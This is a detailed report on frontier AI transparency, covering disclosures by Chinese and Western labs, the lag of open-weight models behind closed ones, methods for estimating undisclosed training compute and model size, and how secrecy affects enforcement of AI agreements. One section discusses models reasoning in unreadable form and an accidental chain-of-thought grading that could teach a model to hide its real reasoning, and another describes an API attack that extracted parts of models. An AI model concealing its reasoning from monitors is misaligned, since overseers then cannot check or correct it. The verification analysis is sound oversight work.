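The V3 check is also harder to repeat for V4. DeepSeek gave V3's chip-hours and cost in the introduction to that model's report, but the V4 report gives neither figure in its introduction or its account of the pre-training setup. Readers can still estimate V4's compute from its size and token count, but they have no second figure to check the estimate against.

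DeepSeek did, however, disclose costly training problems of the kind that American companies now keep from their rivals. It had reported that it never needed to return to an earlier saved version of V3 during training. V4's error rate spiked repeatedly, and returning to an earlier version did not stop the spikes from recurring. DeepSeek published two fixes. The first chooses the experts for each token using slightly older parameters, which slows training by about 20%, so the software switches it on only after a spike. The second caps extreme values inside the model. DeepSeek said it didn't fully understand why these fixes work and was sharing them so that others could investigate.

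Moonshot disclosed a lot about Kimi K3 and much less about K3.1 Pro. For K3, it released the weights, a technical report and parts of its training software. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes by an outsider, describes a 47-page report and six software repositories, including a system for the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot released its method of collecting training data but not the datasets.

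Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro in October with what Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls a launch post rather than a technical report. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", spent on reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. "Substantially larger" could mean twice as much or twenty times as much, and the weights don't show which, because extra training changes the values of the parameters without adding more parameters.

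This is a growing problem for anyone who relies on the rule of six. In V3's training, the stages after the main one took only about 4% of the reported chip-hours, so an outsider could safely ignore them. But during reinforcement learning, a model may generate enormous amounts of text that the published count of training tokens doesn't include. As developers devote more compute to this stage, a paper that gives only the model's size and the tokens in its main training run will leave out a growing share of the compute.

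Alibaba and Zhipu show how much outsiders can learn from open weights even when a developer discloses little else. The name of Alibaba's largest Qwen 3 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, indicates that it has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. Alibaba also disclosed how much data it used, but little about compute. In the *K2-Horizon* comparison, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and two other models each have between 40 billion and 55 billion active parameters. An outsider can therefore estimate what GLM-5.2 costs to run, but would need the token count from Zhipu to estimate how much compute it took to train.

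### Why this is not simply China against the West

DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of their models and Anthropic does not, yet both scored below Anthropic in the 2025 Transparency Index. DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100, Alibaba 26 and Anthropic 46, although DeepSeek disclosed more than Anthropic about compute.

Developers that release open weights can still score poorly on transparency. Wan and colleagues divide these developers into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30.

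Chinese companies keep some models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026, claiming that it rivals the best American models, but did not release the weights. Some Western companies have become more open. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December. The most complete disclosures come from Western organizations that are not frontier developers. Ai2 publishes its training data, and according to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

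### Why Chinese companies release their models

The simplest explanation for why Chinese developers release their weights is that free weights win users abroad. Webster, who analyses Chinese technology policy, points out that DeepSeek's release and Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and that people who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Foreign companies can also run the models on their own servers without sending data to China.

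There is good evidence that the models are popular, but it isn't clear how much of their popularity is due to the open weights, since low prices would attract customers anyway. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one capability index and cost 60% as much.

Openness also brings attention, which a young company needs to raise money and hire people. DeepSeek was little known outside the field before it released its R1 model in January 2025, and Webster thinks other Chinese startups learned from its example that openness attracts attention. This is plausible. DeepMind's researchers have complained about its publishing rules, which suggests that letting staff publish helps a company hire, but there is little direct evidence that researchers chose DeepSeek or Moonshot because they could publish there.

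A shortage of chips may be another reason to release weights. American export controls make it hard for a Chinese company to serve millions of users while training its next model, but if it releases the weights, other companies can serve the model on their own chips. By late July, according to Willison (2026), seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at about Moonshot's prices. K3's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. This gives Moonshot a way to earn money from chips it doesn't own, so the release looks like a sensible business decision.

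The Chinese government encourages these releases. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promotes K3 on the city's official website. Webster warns against reading too much into Xi's line, because the phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 national plan, before modern language models existed, and Xi also asked in the same speech for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster's more useful point is that the government could have stopped any of these releases and didn't.

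Commercial circumstances probably matter more than state policy, since companies under the same government behave differently. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed within weeks of Moonshot releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can serve a closed model to many customers itself, while Moonshot has more to gain from having others host its models.

Developers that trail the leaders also have more reason to be open, because they give away less by publishing their methods and need to offer customers a reason to choose them. This would explain the openness of Mistral and Amazon as well as DeepSeek, and it implies that companies will close their models as they catch up. Qwen4-Max fits that prediction, but K3.1 Pro does not, since Moonshot compared it to the best American models and still released the weights twelve days later.

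### Whether it will last

Chinese officials spent much of 2026 considering restrictions on open models. In May a group of legal experts proposed a tiered system in which developers would register basic open models, submit more advanced ones to a security review, and either withhold the most sensitive ones or offer them only within China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary of the proposal.

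That summer the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, adds that the limits might apply only to future models. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), published the same day, reports that policy analysts warned regulation could change soon.

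The Chinese government published a proposal on 16 October to place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API.

Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could already use both companies' services, and that Beijing wants more control over transfers of the technology itself. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account's assurance that companies could continue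 to commercialise their models "as usual".

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the proposal. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. So the proposal has not ended open releases. Catherine Thorbecke seems right to argue in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't stopping them now but is making clear that it could.

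Because API access is exempt, a Chinese company that lost permission to release its weights could still sell foreigners access to its model over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Foreign customers might notice little difference, but foreign researchers could no longer count the parameters or test the model without its safeguards. A control on exporting technology could in principle also cover detailed papers.

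Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the government already watches Chinese cyberspace closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He takes the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously. Officials were already worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China, according to The Straits Times. They would presumably be just as worried if a Chinese company released an equally powerful model to everyone. Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities may be partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

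Financial pressure could end open releases even if the government doesn't. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Each new model costs more to train, and investors will eventually want their money back. K3's licence already in effect requires payment for some uses. A company that finds the fees too small can decide on its own to keep its next model closed.

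### The three-month gap

How much the public can learn from open weights also depends on how good the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models as of 3 December, using a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so Raschka puts the gap at about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

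The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It has not shrunk steadily over the years. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, separating tests with public questions from those with private ones.

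| Source | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Reasoning, DeepSeek's own estimate for V4-Pro | 3–6 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
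| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that some of the shorter estimates understate how far open models lag. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, or on very similar ones. Three months is therefore probably near the low end for the gap in real ability.

The public does not learn how Anthropic built a model when an open-weight model catches up three months later. Nobody outside the company can inspect Fable 5.1, but researchers can inspect K3.1 Pro, which has matched its score and was built by a different company on different data. They can find out what a model of roughly that ability can do without safeguards, which is valuable because Fable 5.1 could probably do many of the same things. They can't learn how much compute Anthropic used or whether it broke any rule while training.

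Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In the recent work on encryption, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. For such models, the real gap is three months plus however long the companies had them before anyone else did.

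## How outsiders estimate undisclosed training compute and model size

When a developer publishes neither its weights nor its training compute, outsiders must estimate the compute from other evidence. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models for this purpose and explains its three methods in *Estimation*. The most reliable is to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data. The next best is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time. The last resort is to compare the model's test scores with those of models whose developers disclosed their compute.

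Epoch labels each entry by how uncertain it is. "Confident" means there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. For an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, that range is about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The label applies to the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and amount of data), so the compute estimate may be more certain than its label suggests.

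### Counting operations

Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. For a language model, this usually means using the rule of six, which needs only the number of active parameters and training tokens. The rule is slightly crude. For the original 2017 transformer, it gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in vocabulary tables, where the model looks numbers up without doing any arithmetic. Leaving them out lowers the rule's estimate to 6.8 × 10¹⁸. In a model as large as GPT-3, these tables hold too small a share of the parameters to matter.

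This method works well for Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-V3, but the developers of closed frontier models either withhold both inputs or give only a very rough figure for one, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's training text.

### Chips, time and utilisation

Developers are sometimes more willing to talk about their chips. The second method uses this formula:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

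Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. OpenAI said in 2020 that it had trained the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch multiplied that time by the V100's 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

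A frontier training run today is far larger. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so at 35% utilisation the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about seven times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP.

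An outsider who knew the number and type of chips, but not the utilisation or the duration, would face a much wider range:

| Utilisation | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The largest figure is 30 times the smallest. Most of the spread comes from duration, which varies ninefold in the table, while utilisation varies about threefold.

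Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, but its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* collects figures from 10%, for a project that made little effort to be efficient, to 62% for some Google software. Measured values are scarce, and in one analysis Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main training stage at two Chinese companies. It assumes less for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. The figure for this stage is unsettled, with 5–20% given in the body of the article and 1–10% in the appendix. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, the old assumption of 30–50% will probably become less accurate.

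Outsiders have better evidence about how long training runs last. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models and found that frontier training runs had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because chips and methods improve so fast that a company would do better to start later. This gives outsiders a rough upper limit, but a given run could still have lasted anywhere from one month to eight.

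Compute estimates also depend on the type of chip. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, so OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs is consistent with an even wider range of compute than the table shows.

Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third party's estimate to estimate the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the training time at 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, these ranges imply about 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch had much less information about Sora Turbo, a video model, and estimated 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

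### Inferring compute from test results

If the chips are secret too, Epoch can estimate compute from the model's test scores. It collects scores on many tests from models with known compute and, for each test, fits an S-shaped curve of how the score rises with compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. To check the estimate, it leaves out some of the test scores and sees whether the result changes much.

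This method needs no help from the developer, because anyone who can use the model can test it. But it assumes that the developer turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the developers of the comparison models did. Epoch tried to address this for leading models from 2024 by comparing them only with models roughly as efficient as Llama 3 or more so.

Reasoning models made it much harder to infer a model's training compute from its performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that new training techniques let developers cut compute in the main training stage by a factor of ten without losing performance. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, though OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. An estimate of GPT-5's compute based on the performance of older models would have been far too high. Distillation could cause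 the same mistake, since a company that trains its model on the outputs of a rival's can get good scores with relatively little compute.

### The SemiAnalysis account of GPT-4

The best-known figures for GPT-4 came from a leak. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI declined to give any details, the industry research firm SemiAnalysis described the model as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. In this design, each layer had 16 experts and sent each token to two of them, so about 280 billion parameters were active. SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, using about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation.

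The account's figures allow two calculations of the training compute. The rule of six gives 6 × 280 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days at 34% of that peak also come to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agreement makes the account more believable, but all the numbers came from one source, and anyone who knew the rule of six could have chosen them to agree.

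Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, which OpenAI has never confirmed. Taken literally, the label means the estimate could be off by a factor of 31 either way, a range of about 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is only about twice the compute of GPT-3, which is hard to believe for a model so much better, so the label is best read as a warning about the quality of the source.

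A leak can reveal details that outsiders can't calculate, such as the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. But outsiders can't count on leaks, and they usually can't verify the ones they get.

### What a model's answers reveal about its size

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out one feature of a closed model's architecture, its width, directly from the model's outputs.

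Outsiders can estimate a language model's width from its output scores. The width is the length of the list of numbers that the model's last step turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and a model's width is much smaller than its vocabulary, so the scores can't vary freely. If the width were two, every set of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns. An outsider can therefore collect many sets of scores and count the independent patterns. Once the number of sets exceeds the width, more sets add no new patterns, so the count approximates the width. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

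No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of let customers see a model's scores for every token. But OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The team could recover the full set of scores by pushing different tokens to the top. For less than $20, they extracted the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, for under $200.

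A model's width isn't enough to calculate its size, which also depends on the number of layers. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, a model with a width of 2,048 has about 1.2 billion parameters if it has 24 layers and 2.4 billion if it has 48. The size of a mixture-of-experts model also depends on the number of experts, which can't be determined from the width. This method is now largely unavailable because Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

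Newer methods need only a model's ordinary answers, which a provider can't withhold from paying customers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asks models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, such as the year somebody founded a little-known museum. Reasoning can't produce that year, so a model must have it stored in its parameters to answer correctly. Li measured how the share of correct answers rises with size in 93 open-weight models, then used that relationship to estimate the size of closed ones. The 90% range for these estimates is about a factor of three either way. Some models refuse questions they could answer, which makes them look smaller than they are.

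Outsiders can also infer a model's size from its price and speed, since a larger model costs more to run. Li says these estimates could be off by a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know which chips the company uses or how many requests it processes at once. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimates a model's minimum size from how well it continues fragments of well-known texts. The results suggest that some developers have made their models much larger with each generation, while others have kept theirs below a certain size.

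Li's method is harder to use for estimating the training compute of mixture-of-experts models, because the number of correct answers tracks total parameters better than active parameters, and the rule of six uses active parameters.

### Power and satellite images

A data center that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a parameter count, so much of Epoch's recent work estimates how much computing capacity each company has.

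OpenAI's computing capacity is easier to estimate than its competitors'. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes it as the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time as electrical power. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these to the equivalent of about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100s. Capacity in H100 equivalents grew faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

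The conversion depends heavily on which chips OpenAI was using. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100's power draw at about 1,450 watts, including its share of the servers and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much work, so the same power could run GB200s equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. It also estimates a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment rather than the whole site, including cooling.

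For individual sites, Epoch AI buys satellite images and counts the cooling equipment. The *Methodology* for its data centre database explains that nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans outside a building indicate how much power the chips inside can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Permits also help because American data centres usually need permission to run diesel backup generators, and the applications list the number and power of the generators.

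Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4, although equipment specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Epoch can also misread images. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Where possible, it compares several sources. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

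On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database is most likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts. These are small by current standards, but one such site could hold nearly 70,000 H100s, more than four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch's cooling model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside. Even when Epoch knows a site's capacity, it sometimes can't tell who is using it, because cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

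Some private companies may know more than the public does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells businesses its own data centre model, which also uses satellite images.

### Chip sales and spending

Only a few companies design the chips that train frontier models, so researchers can also base estimates on the total chip supply. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch built its chip-sales figures from financial reports and analysts' estimates. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of the chips it makes for Google at about 800,000, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

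Working out who uses the chips is harder. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, but it rents many to other companies and uses others for products such as advertising. Google's parent company has said that around half its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. From this and other clues, Epoch guesses that Google DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of the total. Epoch calls its guess for Meta "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

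Spending gives another check. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing that by typical rental prices gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s at the end of the year, close to the 1.74 million that Epoch gets from the power figures. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000. Spending figures are becoming more common, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

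Anthropic's capacity in 2025 was harder to estimate. Epoch relied mainly on a leaked memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its rival's capacity, but spending figures suggest that the memo, if anything, overstated it, since Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch thinks the mismatch may have arisen because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

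The table gives Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI is the current name for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's leaked memo |
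| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Two large data centres in Memphis |

These ranges are much narrower than those for most closed models. The widest extends a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, compared with a factor of 31 for a "Speculative" training run.

### From a company's resources to one training run

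A company's total computing capacity is weak evidence of how much compute it used to train a particular model. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2025 for a single 90-day run at 35% utilisation, the run would have used about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is an upper limit for a run of that length, and the real figure was certainly far lower, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers.

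Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Most of the rest probably went to experiments, training data generation, and models that OpenAI never released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. Final runs may account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments. Three companies are too few to establish a reliable percentage for other developers.

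A company's computing resources can grow while its training runs shrink, so an outsider who looks only at its data centres may misjudge the trend. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch expected the company's spending on research compute to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. But GPT-5, released that August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

It also isn't always clear what to count as training compute. If a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include the compute used to train the large model or leave it out. Epoch has no agreed answer, and the choice could change the total several-fold.

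Epoch AI's model database includes only publicly known models, so its estimates leave out any others. It had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable new models it listed for 2023. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025.

Evidence from buildings, chips and spending doesn't reveal what a company trained its model on or how. A data centre's cooling fans look the same whether its chips are training a model on licensed textbooks, training it to carry out cyberattacks or running it to answer customers' questions. The model's answers give a few clues. Li found that models that give the same wrong answers to obscure questions are often related, and used this to tell whether a company had retrained a model from scratch or only given an existing one further training. This method doesn't show what the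 further training consisted of.

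## Which breaches of an AI prohibition the missing details could expose

Secrecy would help someone break some international agreements more than others, depending on what the agreement forbids. Proposed prohibitions fall into roughly four kinds. The first limits what goes into a model, for example by capping training compute. The second bans a method, such as training models to reason in a form that people cannot read. The third bans a capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, however the developer produced it. The fourth bans conduct, such as attacking other organisations' computers.

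The table shows which facts would expose a breach and whether frontier developers publish them.

| Prohibition | Example | Facts that would show a breach | Public before 2023? | Public now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on inputs | No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Training compute, or model size and training tokens | Usually | Rarely for closed models, often for Chinese open-weight ones |
| Banned method | No training models to reason in a form people cannot read | Architecture, training method, raw reasoning text | Mostly | Rarely for closed models, partly for open-weight ones |
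| Banned capability | No model that can break into well-protected systems unaided | Results of tests for that ability | Rarely | Often, for released models |
| Banned conduct | No attacks on outside systems | Records of what the model did, or evidence from victims | No | Sometimes, after an incident |

### Limits on inputs

Technical openness is most useful for enforcing a cap on training compute, because developers used to publish the figure that the cap restricts, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. For closed models, outsiders now have to estimate that figure.

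Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and outsiders can estimate compute to within a factor of two. This is optimistic, since even the estimates Epoch AI labels most certain could be off by a factor of three. If the estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is legal, to 3 × 10²⁶, which is three times the limit. Outsiders can prove a breach only if their estimate is above 2 × 10²⁶, and can rule one out only if it is below 5 × 10²⁵.

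A developer could use more than twice the compute the cap allows without outsiders being able to prove it. If a run used 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, outsiders might estimate half that, just below the 2 × 10²⁶ they need to prove a breach. Every possible estimate would prove the breach only if the run used more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In general, if estimates can be wrong by a factor of *f*, outsiders can be sure of proving a breach only if the run exceeds *f*² times the cap.

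| Possible error in the estimate | Estimate that proves a breach | Actual compute at which proof is certain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Factor of 2 | Above 2 × 10²⁶ | Above 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Factor of 3 (Epoch's "Confident") | Above 3 × 10²⁶ | Above 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Factor of 10 ("Likely") | Above 10²⁷ | Above 10²⁸ |
| Factor of 31 ("Speculative") | Above 3.1 × 10²⁷ | Above 9.6 × 10²⁸ |

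The last figure is about 20 times what all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done in 90 days, so a "Speculative" estimate might never prove anything.

If the factor of two covers 90% of cases and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a run estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁶ has about an 83% chance of having broken the cap. That seems enough to justify a government inspection, though probably not a penalty.

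Outsiders could also catch some large breaches without the developer's help. Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation, so the whole range is above the cap. But at 25% utilisation the low end falls to 7.8 × 10²⁵, which is below the cap, so OpenAI could argue that it had complied.

Publishing the exact figure would therefore matter most for runs slightly above the cap. A violator could publish a false figure, but that is riskier than leaving it out, because employees would know it was false. It would also have to be consistent with everything else the company disclosed, as DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours had to be with its size and token count.

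An agreement could also limit training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data, to prevent developers from building models that can do AI research. Google reported exactly 5% for PaLM. Meta reported 17% for Llama 3, which would have revealed a breach. OpenAI has not published the percentage for GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders have no good way to estimate it.

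### Banned methods

Developers monitor their models partly by reading the models' reasoning. They could not do this if a model reasoned in long lists of numbers instead of words, so an agreement might ban training models to reason that way.

A model's reasoning could become unreadable in two ways. A developer could change the architecture so that the model passes its internal numbers from one step of reasoning to the next without turning them into words. An architecture description as detailed as GPT-3's would reveal this, and so would open weights, because nobody could run the model without knowing its architecture. Or a model might keep writing text but drift during training into a shorthand that only it can follow. People would need to see the raw reasoning to notice that.

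Outsiders have neither the architecture nor the full reasoning text of the leading closed models, so they cannot rule out that a summary in fluent English comes from reasoning no human can follow. The excerpts OpenAI has published are clipped but readable, which is only mildly reassuring because OpenAI chose them.

Some banned methods would leave no visible trace even in open weights. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models on their chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could learn to hide its real reasoning. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post summarising the announcement, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking among the affected models and notes that OpenAI found no clear sign of harm. OpenAI had already released these models. If an agreement had banned the practice, customers could have used them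 every day without discovering the breach, because a model's answers don't show which parts of its output the developer rewarded.

### Research that needs few chips

An agreement could go further and restrict the research that leads to better methods. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could check compliance. The paper starts from a draft agreement, which Scher co-wrote, to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until people can build it safely. Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban on research, but doesn't try to settle which research to ban.

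Much research is hard to detect because it needs little computation. Scher cites Peter Barnett's 2025 study, which found that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. That amount of computation is a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap, and would take eight H100s about four days at 35% utilisation.

By Epoch's figures, eight H100s and their share of the servers draw about 12 kilowatts. Epoch's database of data centres is most likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, which is more than 8,000 times as much power. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small in the world.

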